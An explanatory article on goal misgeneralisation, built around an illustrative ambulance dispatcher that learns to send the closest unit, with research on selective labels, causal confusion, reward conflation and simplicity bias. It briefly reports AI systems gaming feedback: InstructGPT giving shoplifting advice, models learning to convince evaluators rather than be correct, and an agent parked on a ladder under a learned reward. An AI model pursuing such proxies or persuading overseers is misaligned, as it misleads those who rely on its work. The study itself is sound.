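# How decision systems learn a proxy that fits the training data and fails in deployment

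## A dispatcher that learns to send the closest unit

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine-learning system is trained on past cases with correct feedback but learns a simpler aim than the one its designers intended. This can happen because both aims led to the same action in nearly all of those cases. The problem becomes visible only when conditions change and the two aims call for different actions. The system then works as skilfully as before, but towards the wrong aim. Researchers have studied this mostly in agents that move through simulated worlds, but any program that learns decisions from earlier decisions can fail in the same way, including programs that send ambulances or grant access to files.

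An emergency dispatcher shows how it happens. The case is an illustration with round numbers; no city has reported it.

A city trains a program on 10,000 past calls. Each record lists the caller's location and complaint, the position, crew and equipment of every free unit, and the unit that reviewers later judged the right one to send. Nearly all units in the city have the same crew and equipment, so the closest free unit was the right one in 9,950 of the calls. In the other 50, the caller needed a specialised unit that was farther away. The program learns to follow the closest-idle rule, which always sends the closest free unit, and it matches the reviewers' judgement in 99.5% of the calls.

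Then the city adds crisis teams and advanced medical units. Because the units now differ, the closest free one is wrong in 30% of calls. The program still sends it, so its score drops to 70%. Over 10,000 calls, it now sends the wrong unit 3,000 times instead of 50. Another rule, "send the closest unit able to help", would score 100% on both the old and new calls, but on the old calls that is only half a percentage point better than the program's rule.

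In this story, the reviewers marked the right unit in all 10,000 calls, including the 50 unusual ones, and the records included the equipment information needed to tell the units apart. But ignoring the equipment added almost nothing to the training error.

### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation a system can face. "Send the closest free unit" is a policy, and so is "send the closest unit able to help". A *reward* is the score that training is designed to increase. The city's reward is 1 when the program picks the right unit and 0 when it picks any other.

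The *true goal* is what the city wants, which is for the right help to reach the caller in time. A *proxy goal*, or proxy, is a simpler aim that leads to the same action in most training cases but not in all possible cases. Here the proxy is to get the closest free unit to the caller. Saying that the dispatcher pursues this goal describes its decisions and does not assume that it wants anything. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat a goal as only a reward function, a way of scoring what happens. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) consider only whether a system's behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a certain task well, and they do not require the system to represent a goal internally.

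A *distinguishing case* is a situation in which following the proxy gives a clearly worse result than following the true goal. The 50 unusual calls were distinguishing cases. A psychiatric emergency is not one if a crisis team is the closest free unit, because both rules send that team and the call doesn't show which rule the program has learned.

The *training distribution* is how often each kind of case occurs in the data a system learned from, and the *deployment distribution* is how often each kind occurs where the system is used. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the two. For the dispatcher, distinguishing cases rose from 0.5% of calls in training to 30% in deployment. This could have happened without any change in the callers, because new vehicles were enough to change which unit was right. *Out-of-distribution* cases are those that were rare or absent in the training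 distribution, such as a call where a crisis team is free two streets farther away than an ordinary ambulance.

A policy's *regret* in a case is the best obtainable result minus the result the policy gets. With the city's 0-or-1 reward, the closest-idle rule has a regret of 1 on each distinguishing call and 0 on every other call. Its average regret therefore equals the share of distinguishing calls, which rises from 0.005 to 0.30.

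*Underspecification* means that many different rules fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues work through a small example that needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. In one past choice she took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a night flight with a stop costing 4 and a daytime flight with a stop costing 8. Her weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13. The assistant happens to settle on weights of +1, −5 and +2, which give them 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight scores highest. Both sets of weights also reproduce her other recorded choice, because in both choices she was avoiding a stop. But the assistant's weights favour expensive night flights, and when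 Alice next needs a ticket, it books the worst one available.

Better labels would not have helped the assistant, because Alice's choices contained no errors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a program learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer whose labels are always right. The program may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data cannot include reliable labels for that code. The dispatcher's record is slightly less ambiguous than the data in either of these cases, because it includes 50 calls that count against the closest-idle rule, but ignoring them lowers the program's accuracy by just half a percentage point.

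### Telling it from other failures

Research on the problem began by distinguishing two ways a system can fail under a shift. Langosco, Koch and colleagues credit Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Mikulik (2019) with perhaps the first explicit statement of this distinction. Their own paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2021), gave what they describe as the first demonstrations of the problem in trained agents. In the best known, an agent that had always found a coin at the end of a game level ran past the coin once the researchers moved it. An early version of the paper called the problem "objective robustness failure". They later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, who extended the definition from agents trained by reward to any learning system.

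In a *capability failure*, by contrast, a system stops acting competently towards any goal after a shift. If the program had responded to the new vehicles by sending units at random, its choices would have served neither the city's goal nor the proxy. But the closest-idle dispatcher still finds the closest free unit in a changed fleet, and it would score 100% if judged by closeness alone.

Langosco and colleagues think the competent failure may be the more dangerous one, because a capable system can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one only causes accidents. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a simulated agent learned to follow a partner through a course. When they paired it with a partner that took a wrong route, it kept following and received a large negative reward. Idling or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The dispatcher is a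 less clear example, because sending the closest unit is still right in 70% of calls and random dispatch would do far worse. But a city would notice random dispatch very quickly, whereas the closest unit arrives fast, which looks like good service even when it brings the wrong crew.

Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the system still be *able* to do the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether quick tuning, compared with training from scratch, would get the system to do the task well. The dispatcher meets this condition if tuning on a modest batch of new calls soon gets it to send the right units. If the records left out crew and equipment, no amount of tuning would let the program tell a crisis team from an ordinary ambulance. It would still send the wrong units to the same 30% of callers, but the failure would be one of capability, and the fix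 would be to supply the missing information.

A score can also drop because a system pursues the right goal less accurately. Suppose a dispatcher did learn to send the closest unit able to help, but roadworks upset its travel-time estimates for a season. It would sometimes send the second-closest suitable unit, and no other goal would explain its mistakes. In all 3,000 errors of the closest-idle rule, by contrast, a nearer unit went where a farther one was needed. Shah and colleagues therefore call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system's behaviour is close to the best possible for some non-trivial task. A score of 70% doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, so somebody has to look at which calls went wrong.

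*Specification gaming* is harder to tell apart from misgeneralisation, because the dispatcher can behave identically in both cases. In specification gaming, a system scores well on a reward or metric that failed to express what the designers wanted. Suppose the city had rewarded short drives instead of right units. The program would have learned the same closest-idle rule, and after the new vehicles arrived it would have sent the same wrong units to the same addresses. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by the system's score on its reward, which stays high if the system is exploiting a bad specification and is low if it has misgeneralised. The dispatcher would still score 100% on a reward for short drives, so the city would see no problem in its own metric. With a reward for sending the right unit, the score falls to 70%, and the city can see the fall if someone is still judging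 calls after deployment.

The repair also depends on what the city rewarded. If it rewarded short drives, it has to change the reward, because more training calls would still reward short drives. If it rewarded sending the right unit, it can keep the reward but needs more training calls in which the closest unit is the wrong one to send.

Shah and colleagues describe both failures using three objectives. The *ideal* objective is what the designers have in mind, the *design* objective is what they build into the scoring, and the *revealed* objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation from a gap between the design and revealed objectives. For the dispatcher, the ideal objective is sending the right help in time. The design objective is the reviewers' marking, which captures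 the ideal well enough, and the revealed objective is sending the closest unit.

The distinction has since appeared in documents written for governments. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe goal misgeneralisation as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. They distinguish it from "goal misspecification", in which the goal that a developer or user supplies is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. As an example of misspecification, they cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers right more often. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the designers specify the true goal and the learner arrives at the proxy by itself.

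*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes goal misgeneralisation more loosely. It distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, its term for exploiting a misspecified reward, because goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the specification is correct. But it adds that the specification changes at deployment. The specification does not have to change, and it stays the same in the dispatch case, because the city wants the right help in time both before and after it buys the new vehicles. If the city had changed what it wanted, an outdated dispatcher would be no surprise.

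In real systems, it can be hard to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from wrong feedback, because outsiders rarely see the feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation because training had contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. However, the people rating answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was wrong and the case falls outside the definition of goal misgeneralisation. One of the model's developers guessed that raters disagreed on such questions, making the feedback noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle whether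 the case qualified.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count *shortcuts* as goal misgeneralisation. Shortcuts are decision rules that do well on standard tests by using a feature that is not reliable elsewhere. For example, one image classifier judged skin lesions more likely to be malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. Shah and colleagues are willing to count this as goal misgeneralisation, with "detect rulers" as the wrong goal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) classes shortcut learning as a capability failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues see shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation as similar, but use the second term only when the learner has picked up a shortcut reward function rather than a shortcut policy.

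The dispatcher is close to the line between following a rule and pursuing a goal. It makes one choice per call, so "follows the rule of sending the closest unit" and "pursues the goal of closeness" describe the same decisions. If a bridge closes and the program works out which unit is closest by the remaining roads, one could argue that it is pursuing a goal, because it adjusts its means to a fixed end. A sceptic would answer that a travel-time formula does the same. The distinction makes no difference to callers, but it matters more for a system that plans over many steps, because such a system can find ways to reach the wrong goal that nobody saw it use in training.

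## How the training record makes a proxy look right

In the dispatch example, reviewers marked the right unit for each of the city's 10,000 past calls. Without them, the city would have to train the program on what its dispatchers did and how the callers fared. Such a record can favour the closest-idle rule even if every line is accurate, because past decisions affect which facts end up in it.

### Copying the dispatchers

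The simplest way to train on past decisions is *behavioural cloning*, in which a program learns to predict an expert's action from the information the expert had. Here, the label on each call is the unit the dispatcher sent. Suppose the dispatchers sent the closest idle unit in the 9,950 ordinary calls and, out of habit, in the other 50 as well. The closest-idle rule then matches the record in 100% of calls. Training would push the program away from the better rule, "send the closest unit able to help", because that rule matches the record in only 99.5% of calls, differing on the 50 that the dispatchers got wrong.

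More careful dispatchers would have sent the specialised unit in those 50 calls, and the record would be as good as the reviewers' marks. But it would still contain the dispatchers' choices without their reasons. A dispatcher who sends the closest ambulance to a fall because she knows that every crew can treat it leaves the same entry as one who never thinks about crews at all.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using consistent expert decisions as labels where the real outcome is missing, but only if there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. Dispatchers who send the closest unit 99.5% of the time are consistent, but in a city where the ambulances are nearly identical, they would be just as consistent without good judgement.

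After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, and nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), biomedical researchers very commonly assume that these decisions were correct and label such patients as ones who would not have recovered. A model trained on those labels can learn to repeat the doctors' errors. If doctors then act on its predictions, they withdraw support from more patients of the same kind, which makes the predictions self-fulfilling.

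### No result for the unit that stayed behind

If the city trained on results instead of the dispatchers' choices, it would have only the result of the unit that went to each call. If an ordinary ambulance attended a psychiatric emergency and the caller ended up in hospital, nobody knows whether a crisis team from across town would have prevented that. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if a judge released that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past detentions therefore remove some of the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are built to predict.

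In lending, outcomes are missing only for applicants who were refused. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company whose officers had decided every past application. He could use repayment data to check a program's refusal of someone the officers had approved, but not its approval of someone they had refused, because that person never received a loan. Without further assumptions, an evaluator can only count all the unknown cases first as defaults and then as repayments, and report the range.

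The same calculation works for the dispatcher. The closest-idle rule and "send the closest unit able to help" pick different units only in distinguishing cases. Dispatchers following the closest-idle rule never sent the farther unit in those cases, so the record doesn't show how it would have done. In the old city, 50 of the 10,000 calls were distinguishing cases. If the other 9,950 went well, the better rule would have succeeded in between 99.5% and 100% of calls, a range so narrow that few people would investigate it. After the new vehicles arrive, the rules differ on 3,000 calls in 10,000, and the range widens to between 70% and 100%. Collecting more calls doesn't narrow the range as long as dispatchers keep sending the closest idle unit to all of them.

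Variety in the decisions narrows the uncertainty about how a program acting alone would perform. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) that uses a randomised trial of two decision systems, such as loan officers with and without AI advice. Each system approves some people whom the other would refuse, so the trial reveals more outcomes and gives tighter bounds on the program's performance. The bounds still leave a gap because the outcomes of cases that both systems refuse remain unknown. If dispatchers in both halves of a trial sent the closest unit to every psychiatric call, the city would learn nothing about how crisis teams would handle those calls.

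Retraining a program on its own decisions can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example, a model that multiplies a feature, x, by a single adjustable weight and accepts a case if the result is at least 0. With any positive weight, the model accepts only cases where x is 1. Because all of these cases have the label 1, retraining on them alone drives the weight to the largest value allowed.

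Selective labels can even reverse what a model learns. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test that only some patients get. Some forms of the disease are clearly visible on an ECG, while others may not be visible at all. Doctors order the test if the ECG looks bad, but also if they see worrying symptoms or blood results that the model can't access. So a tested patient with a normal ECG is someone whose doctors had another reason to worry.

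The simulation's settings show how strong this effect can be. Patients with the hidden form of the disease have outside warning signs 90% of the time, and other patients 10% of the time. Doctors test 90% of patients with warning signs. Of those without, they test 5% if the ECG looks as safe as possible and 90% if it looks as bad as possible. Among patients with the safest ECG, doctors therefore test 81.5% of those with the hidden form (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) but only 13.5% of the others (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05). This makes the odds of the hidden form about six times as high among tested patients as among all patients with that ECG. Among patients with the worst ECG, doctors test 90% of both groups, so the odds stay the same.

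Suppose a third of all patients have the hidden form, regardless of their ECG. In the simulation, among patients without the hidden form, the visible form affects 5% of those with the safest ECG and 35% of those with the worst. In total, about 37% of patients with the safest ECG and 57% of those with the worst are then ill.

| ECG | Ill, among tested patients | Ill, among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
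| Safest | 76% | 14% |
| Worst | 57% | 57% |

A model that fit the data on tested patients perfectly would rate the safer ECG as the more dangerous one. The correct ranking is reversed among untested patients, for whom a hospital might want the model's advice.

Schubert and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital data. They trained three ECG models to predict which tested patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients and 0.381 to 0.478 on untested ones. Models trained only on forms of the disease visible on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

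The two groups had different outcome measures. Untested patients have no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days. Such events can have other causes, and not every missed case leads to one. This noise could explain part of the drop, but it should pull a score towards 0.5 and would not easily push one well below that.

### Good treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe

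*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another system learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

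Pneumonia patients with asthma really did have a lower death rate than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk on the same case, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. But a model meant to decide who needs a hospital bed would have treated the low death rate as a reason to send these patients home, where they would have been at much higher risk.

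The record accurately showed outcomes under intensive care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen without it. The model's predictions would have stayed accurate as long as doctors kept admitting asthma patients. Using the model to decide admissions would itself have caused the distribution shift by removing the care that made the predictions true.

A dispatch record could mislead in the same way. If dispatchers always sent two crews to callers with chest pain, and those callers did well, a program that predicts danger from past outcomes could learn that chest pain is a minor complaint. It might then send one crew, or put the call at the back of the queue.

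The researchers predicted the asthma failure but never observed it, because they decided against using the neural networks on patients. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have repaired the networks for asthma, for example by removing that feature. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, perhaps one about pregnant women, who may also receive unusually aggressive care.

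Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. A low death rate alone does not show whether a condition is mild or well treated.

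### A by-product of the decision predicts the decision

A record can also contain features that accompany an action without being a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by copying a human. The camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can fit the recordings well by braking when the light is on. It does badly when it drives itself, because the light now comes on only if the program has already braked. A second program, with the dashboard masked, has to look at the road and drives well.

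They call this *causal misidentification*, and others call it *causal confusion*. To test it, they trained programs to copy experts on five simulated control tasks, including driving a car up a hill and playing several Atari games. One version of each program also received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen in the Atari games. The other version received random noise in place of the action or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen.

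Programs trained with and without the previous action as an input both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When they took control, however, the programs given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the program given the previous action predicted the held-back recordings more accurately but played worse.

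The training record makes the mistake hard to avoid. In the hill-climbing task, the experts based their actions on two variables. de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action and got 0.707 and 0.377 bits for these two, and 0.654 bits for the previous action. The previous action was irrelevant, yet it predicted the next action better than one of the real causes did. Standard statistical tests for causes did not help either. Once the researchers accounted for the previous moment, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because the present state of the simulated car follows almost entirely from what happened just before. The researchers instead found the right inputs by intervention. They trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the task, and identified the right one within tens of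 trial runs.

Wang and colleagues report a more realistic case, driving in a detailed video game. A program that received the car's past positions predicted demonstrations held out of training better than one that didn't. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834, compared with 0.989 for the other program. But it drove only about 54% as far and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. Collision counts varied widely, and Wang and colleagues did not test why including past positions made the driving worse, so the results are consistent with causal confusion but don't prove it.

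Training keeps an input like the brake light because that input is useful on the training data. Adding inputs to a risk model can therefore do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view to the contrary, that extra inputs are harmless because training will discard the useless ones.

Later papers address narrower versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers programs that receive a history of observations and learn to repeat the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked to train the program to attend to the same things.

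A dispatch log could easily contain information that was added as a result of the dispatcher's decision. Suppose the software fills in a route only after the dispatcher has chosen a unit. A program trained on finished records could learn to pick whichever unit has a route attached, and it would match the dispatchers in all 10,000 calls. That rule would not work on a live call, because no unit has a route until one has been chosen.

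### A step towards the goal gets valued as the goal

Programs that infer what people want from their choices can also mistake the causes of those choices. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports an experiment where this happened on three robot tasks, even when people had supplied many preferences. Such inference is hard partly because people often choose a thing for what it leads to.

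*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. The preference for close units in the dispatch record is ambiguous in the same way. Closeness matters because it usually gets help to the caller sooner, but a learner could conclude that the dispatchers valued closeness itself.

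The paper uses a world with three states to show that valuing a useful step can be disastrous, even though it should encourage an agent to take that step. In the *common state*, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. Leaving takes it to the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, where it receives a large reward, M, and then returns to the common state. The human wants the agent to keep repeating this cycle.

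With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get. Suppose the agent learns a slightly wrong reward, in which the instrumental goal gives +1, a twentieth of the terminal reward. A round then appears to earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 1 per step, so the agent goes there and never leaves.

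Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. They distinguish the *reward* of a state, r, from its *value*, V, which also counts the rewards it can be expected to lead to. A learned reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V

for some β above 0 and up to 1. However small β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the agent that maximises this mixture gets the worst possible result in the three-state world.

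A common training method can produce this mixture by itself. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that they judge only what happens within each clip. But people may also consider where a clip leaves the agent. If they do, and each clip is a single step from the same starting point, the method learns V instead of r, even with unlimited data. In the three-state world, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 1/100. Going round is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so the agent gets stuck in nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing.

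The result about learning V in place of r holds beyond the three-state world, but the proofs that the agent gets stuck apply only to that world. Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards, but they point to a trained agent that behaved much like the one in their example. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must use a ladder on its way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests conflation, although nobody has isolated the cause.

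The dispatcher in the running example cannot get stuck like this, because each call ends once it chooses a unit. A system that also decided where ambulances wait could do more damage. It might keep crews parked near likely callers instead of sending them out, since an ambulance on its way to hospital is no longer close to the next caller.

### When the label itself is the wrong one

A different fault arises when designers train on a quantity that does not measure what they want. A standard example is the use of health-care cost as a stand-in for illness, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* also gives cost as an example of a proxy label for health-care need. Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Someone who is very ill but struggles to see a doctor may have low costs, and a model that predicts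 cost perfectly will then rate that person as healthy.

This is misspecification because the model has learned exactly the target its designers chose. The error is present from the first day, without any distribution shift. The asthma model, by contrast, predicted death, which was the outcome the hospital cared about, and its predictions would have failed only once the hospital changed its care in response to them.

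Some of the other cases are harder to classify. If dispatchers sent the wrong unit in 50 calls and the city used their choices as labels, those 50 labels were wrong, so copying them does not count as goal misgeneralisation. In the reward-learning case, people's choices were correct and the learner inferred the wrong reward from them, but a second stage of training then optimised that reward exactly as written. Marklund and colleagues call that reward misspecified, though no designer chose it. The ECG study has both faults, since its models learned from selectively tested patients and used a treatment decision as a stand-in for disease.

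Designers sometimes have good reason to choose a proxy. In *Learning under random distributional shifts*, Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) consider programs that assign asylum seekers to places where they are likely to do well. Long-term outcomes are known only for people who arrived some time ago, and conditions may have changed since. Short-term outcomes are more recent but measure something slightly different. In their formula for the error of a model trained on short-term outcomes, one part comes from using the proxy and remains even if conditions do not change. The rest grows with the size of the shift. They therefore use older records to learn how short-term outcomes relate to long-term ones, and recent records to predict the short-term outcomes. On Dutch asylum data and data from an American early-education programme, this gave substantially lower error than using either kind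 of outcome alone.

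## Why the learner settles on the cheaper rule

Suppose the city does have its reviewers' marks. Then the rule "send the closest unit able to help" matches every call, and "send the closest idle unit" matches nearly every call. A program could also match every call by sending the closest idle unit to all but the 50 addresses where that was wrong. Which of these rules it learns depends on how training searches among them, and partly on chance.

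### Equal scores, different rules

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much chance matters by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which fixes chance choices such as a network's starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

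The same researchers examined a hospital model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test that most patients have in the morning, but patients who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other hours. The hour of a test therefore gives some information about how worried the staff were, much as the brake light in the previous section did about the driver. Fifteen versions of the model scored similarly when tested on ordinary patient records. When the researchers shifted the times in those records and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread apart. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in the records. In a preliminary trial, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary records, so the model did not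 need the times to score well.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a case where the training data conflict with the behavior the designers want. If the city trained the program on careless dispatchers' choices, the closest-idle rule would fit best, so every copy should learn the same fault. With the reviewers' marks, the better rule is just as accurate, and a copy may or may not learn it. Chance can explain why copies differ, but not why simple rules turn up so often.

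### A preference for simple rules

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers have often used it to explain why neural networks work well on new data even though they are flexible enough to fit random labels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm.

The researchers measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces needed to form a boundary between two classes. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and all negative ones to the left, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts. Each example in the study consisted of 50 numbers. Separating the classes took one cut on one of these numbers and four cuts on each of the other 49. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example correctly.

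Networks of several designs used only the simple number. Scrambling the other 49 numbers changed none of their answers, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks trained on the same amount of data without the simple number learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks could have learned the harder features too.

Another of their experiments is closer to the dispatch case, because the simple feature was sometimes wrong. It could predict 95% of labels, while each of the complex features could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature, scoring 94% to 95% on new examples but 98.4% to 99.9% on their training examples. They had fitted most of the exceptions, presumably by memorising them, without learning the rule behind them. A flexible dispatch program could do the same with the 50 unusual addresses, getting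 a perfect training score but still sending the wrong unit to the next psychiatric emergency.

### A dispatcher with two weights

Logistic regression has too few weights to memorise addresses, which makes it easier to see what the 50 calls do during training. Suppose the program compares two units on each call, the closest free unit and a specialised one farther away. It has a closeness weight, *c*, and an ability weight, *a*. The score of the closer unit is

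*s* = *c* − *a x*

where *x* is 1 if only the farther unit can help and 0 if both can. The program sends the closer unit with probability 1/(1 + e^−*s*). It therefore favours the right unit in a distinguishing case only if *a* is larger than *c*.

If all units are identical, *x* is 0 in every call. Changing *a* then changes no prediction, so training leaves *a* at its starting value. Suppose two programs both learn *c* = 5, but one started with *a* = 0 and the other with *a* = 8. They behave identically on every training call, but after the city buys its new vehicles, the first sends the closest unit to a psychiatric emergency and the second sends the crisis team.

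In the running example, 50 of the 10,000 calls have *x* = 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss* on each call, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the right unit. If both weights start at 0, that probability is 0.5 on every call and the loss is 0.693. The total loss is 6,931, of which the 50 distinguishing calls contribute 35, or half a per cent.

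Training by *gradient descent* moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. Each call pushes on the weights it involves with a force of 1 minus the probability given to the right unit, which is 0.5 at the start. The 9,950 ordinary calls push *c* up with a total force of 4,975. The other 50 push *c* down and *a* up, each with a total force of 25. Averaged over all calls, the push is 0.495 on *c* and 0.0025 on *a*, so *c*, the closeness weight, starts out growing 198 times as fast as *a*.

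If each step adds the average push to each weight, training goes roughly as follows:

| Steps | Closeness weight | Ability weight | Probability of right unit, ordinary calls | Probability of right unit, distinguishing calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.04 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.35 | 0.47 | 98.7% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5.47 | 4.5 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 1,400 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 99.7% | 50% |

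After one step, the program already favours the right unit in all the ordinary calls. Over the first 100 steps, the average loss falls by 95%, from 0.693 to 0.032, while the program becomes increasingly confident about the wrong unit in the other 50 calls. By then, those 50 calls make up about 60% of the remaining loss, and each affects the weight update 77 times as much as an ordinary call. But they are so few that they raise the ability weight by only about 0.005 per step, and it takes about 1,400 steps to catch up.

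Longer training fixes this dispatcher, but a city might easily stop after 100 steps, when the loss has almost stopped falling. *Weight decay*, a common precaution against overfitting, could also keep the program from ever learning the better rule. It adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, here λ/2 times (*c*² + *a*²). If λ is above about 0.0005, the ability weight never overtakes the closeness weight, because the penalty outweighs what the program would gain on 50 calls. Some training methods give rare cases extra weight for this reason.

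### Calls that stop teaching

In this small model, the ordinary calls carry no information about ability. In a richer record some would, for instance if the closer of the two units was also the only one that could help. Training on such a call would raise both weights. But by step 100 the closeness weight alone gives the right unit a probability of 98.7%, so the call can raise the ability weight by at most about a fortieth as much as it could at the start of training.

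*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect. In the case it analyzes, one feature appears in every example and another in only a fraction of them, and learning the frequent feature slows learning of the rarer one.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a broader theory for networks trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in the dispatch example. They proved that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They also trained a network on two groups of points that it could separate only by using both horizontal and vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly so that horizontal position was enough, the network largely ignored vertical position. Training longer, adding weight decay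 or changing the optimisation method did not fix this.

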